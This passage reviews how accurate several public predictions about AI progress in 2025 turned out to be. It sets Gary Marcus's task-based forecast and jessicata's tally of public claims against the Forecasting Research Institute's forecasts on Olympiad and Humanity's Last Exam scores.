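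Marcus did better when he named particular tasks. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single system would manage more than four of the tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on. The tasks included writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. jessicata judged the prediction correct, although one reader thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do the coding task.

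Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata checked were too optimistic, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters were too pessimistic about the Olympiad and probably about software. She collected striking public statements, and she notes that people who make these about the near future tend to expect a lot. The questions also differed. Many of the failed predictions she collected were about whole jobs, while the institute's forecasters underestimated AI on tests with clear answers. That would fit the idea that AI improves faster where results are easy to check, but there are exceptions. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%.
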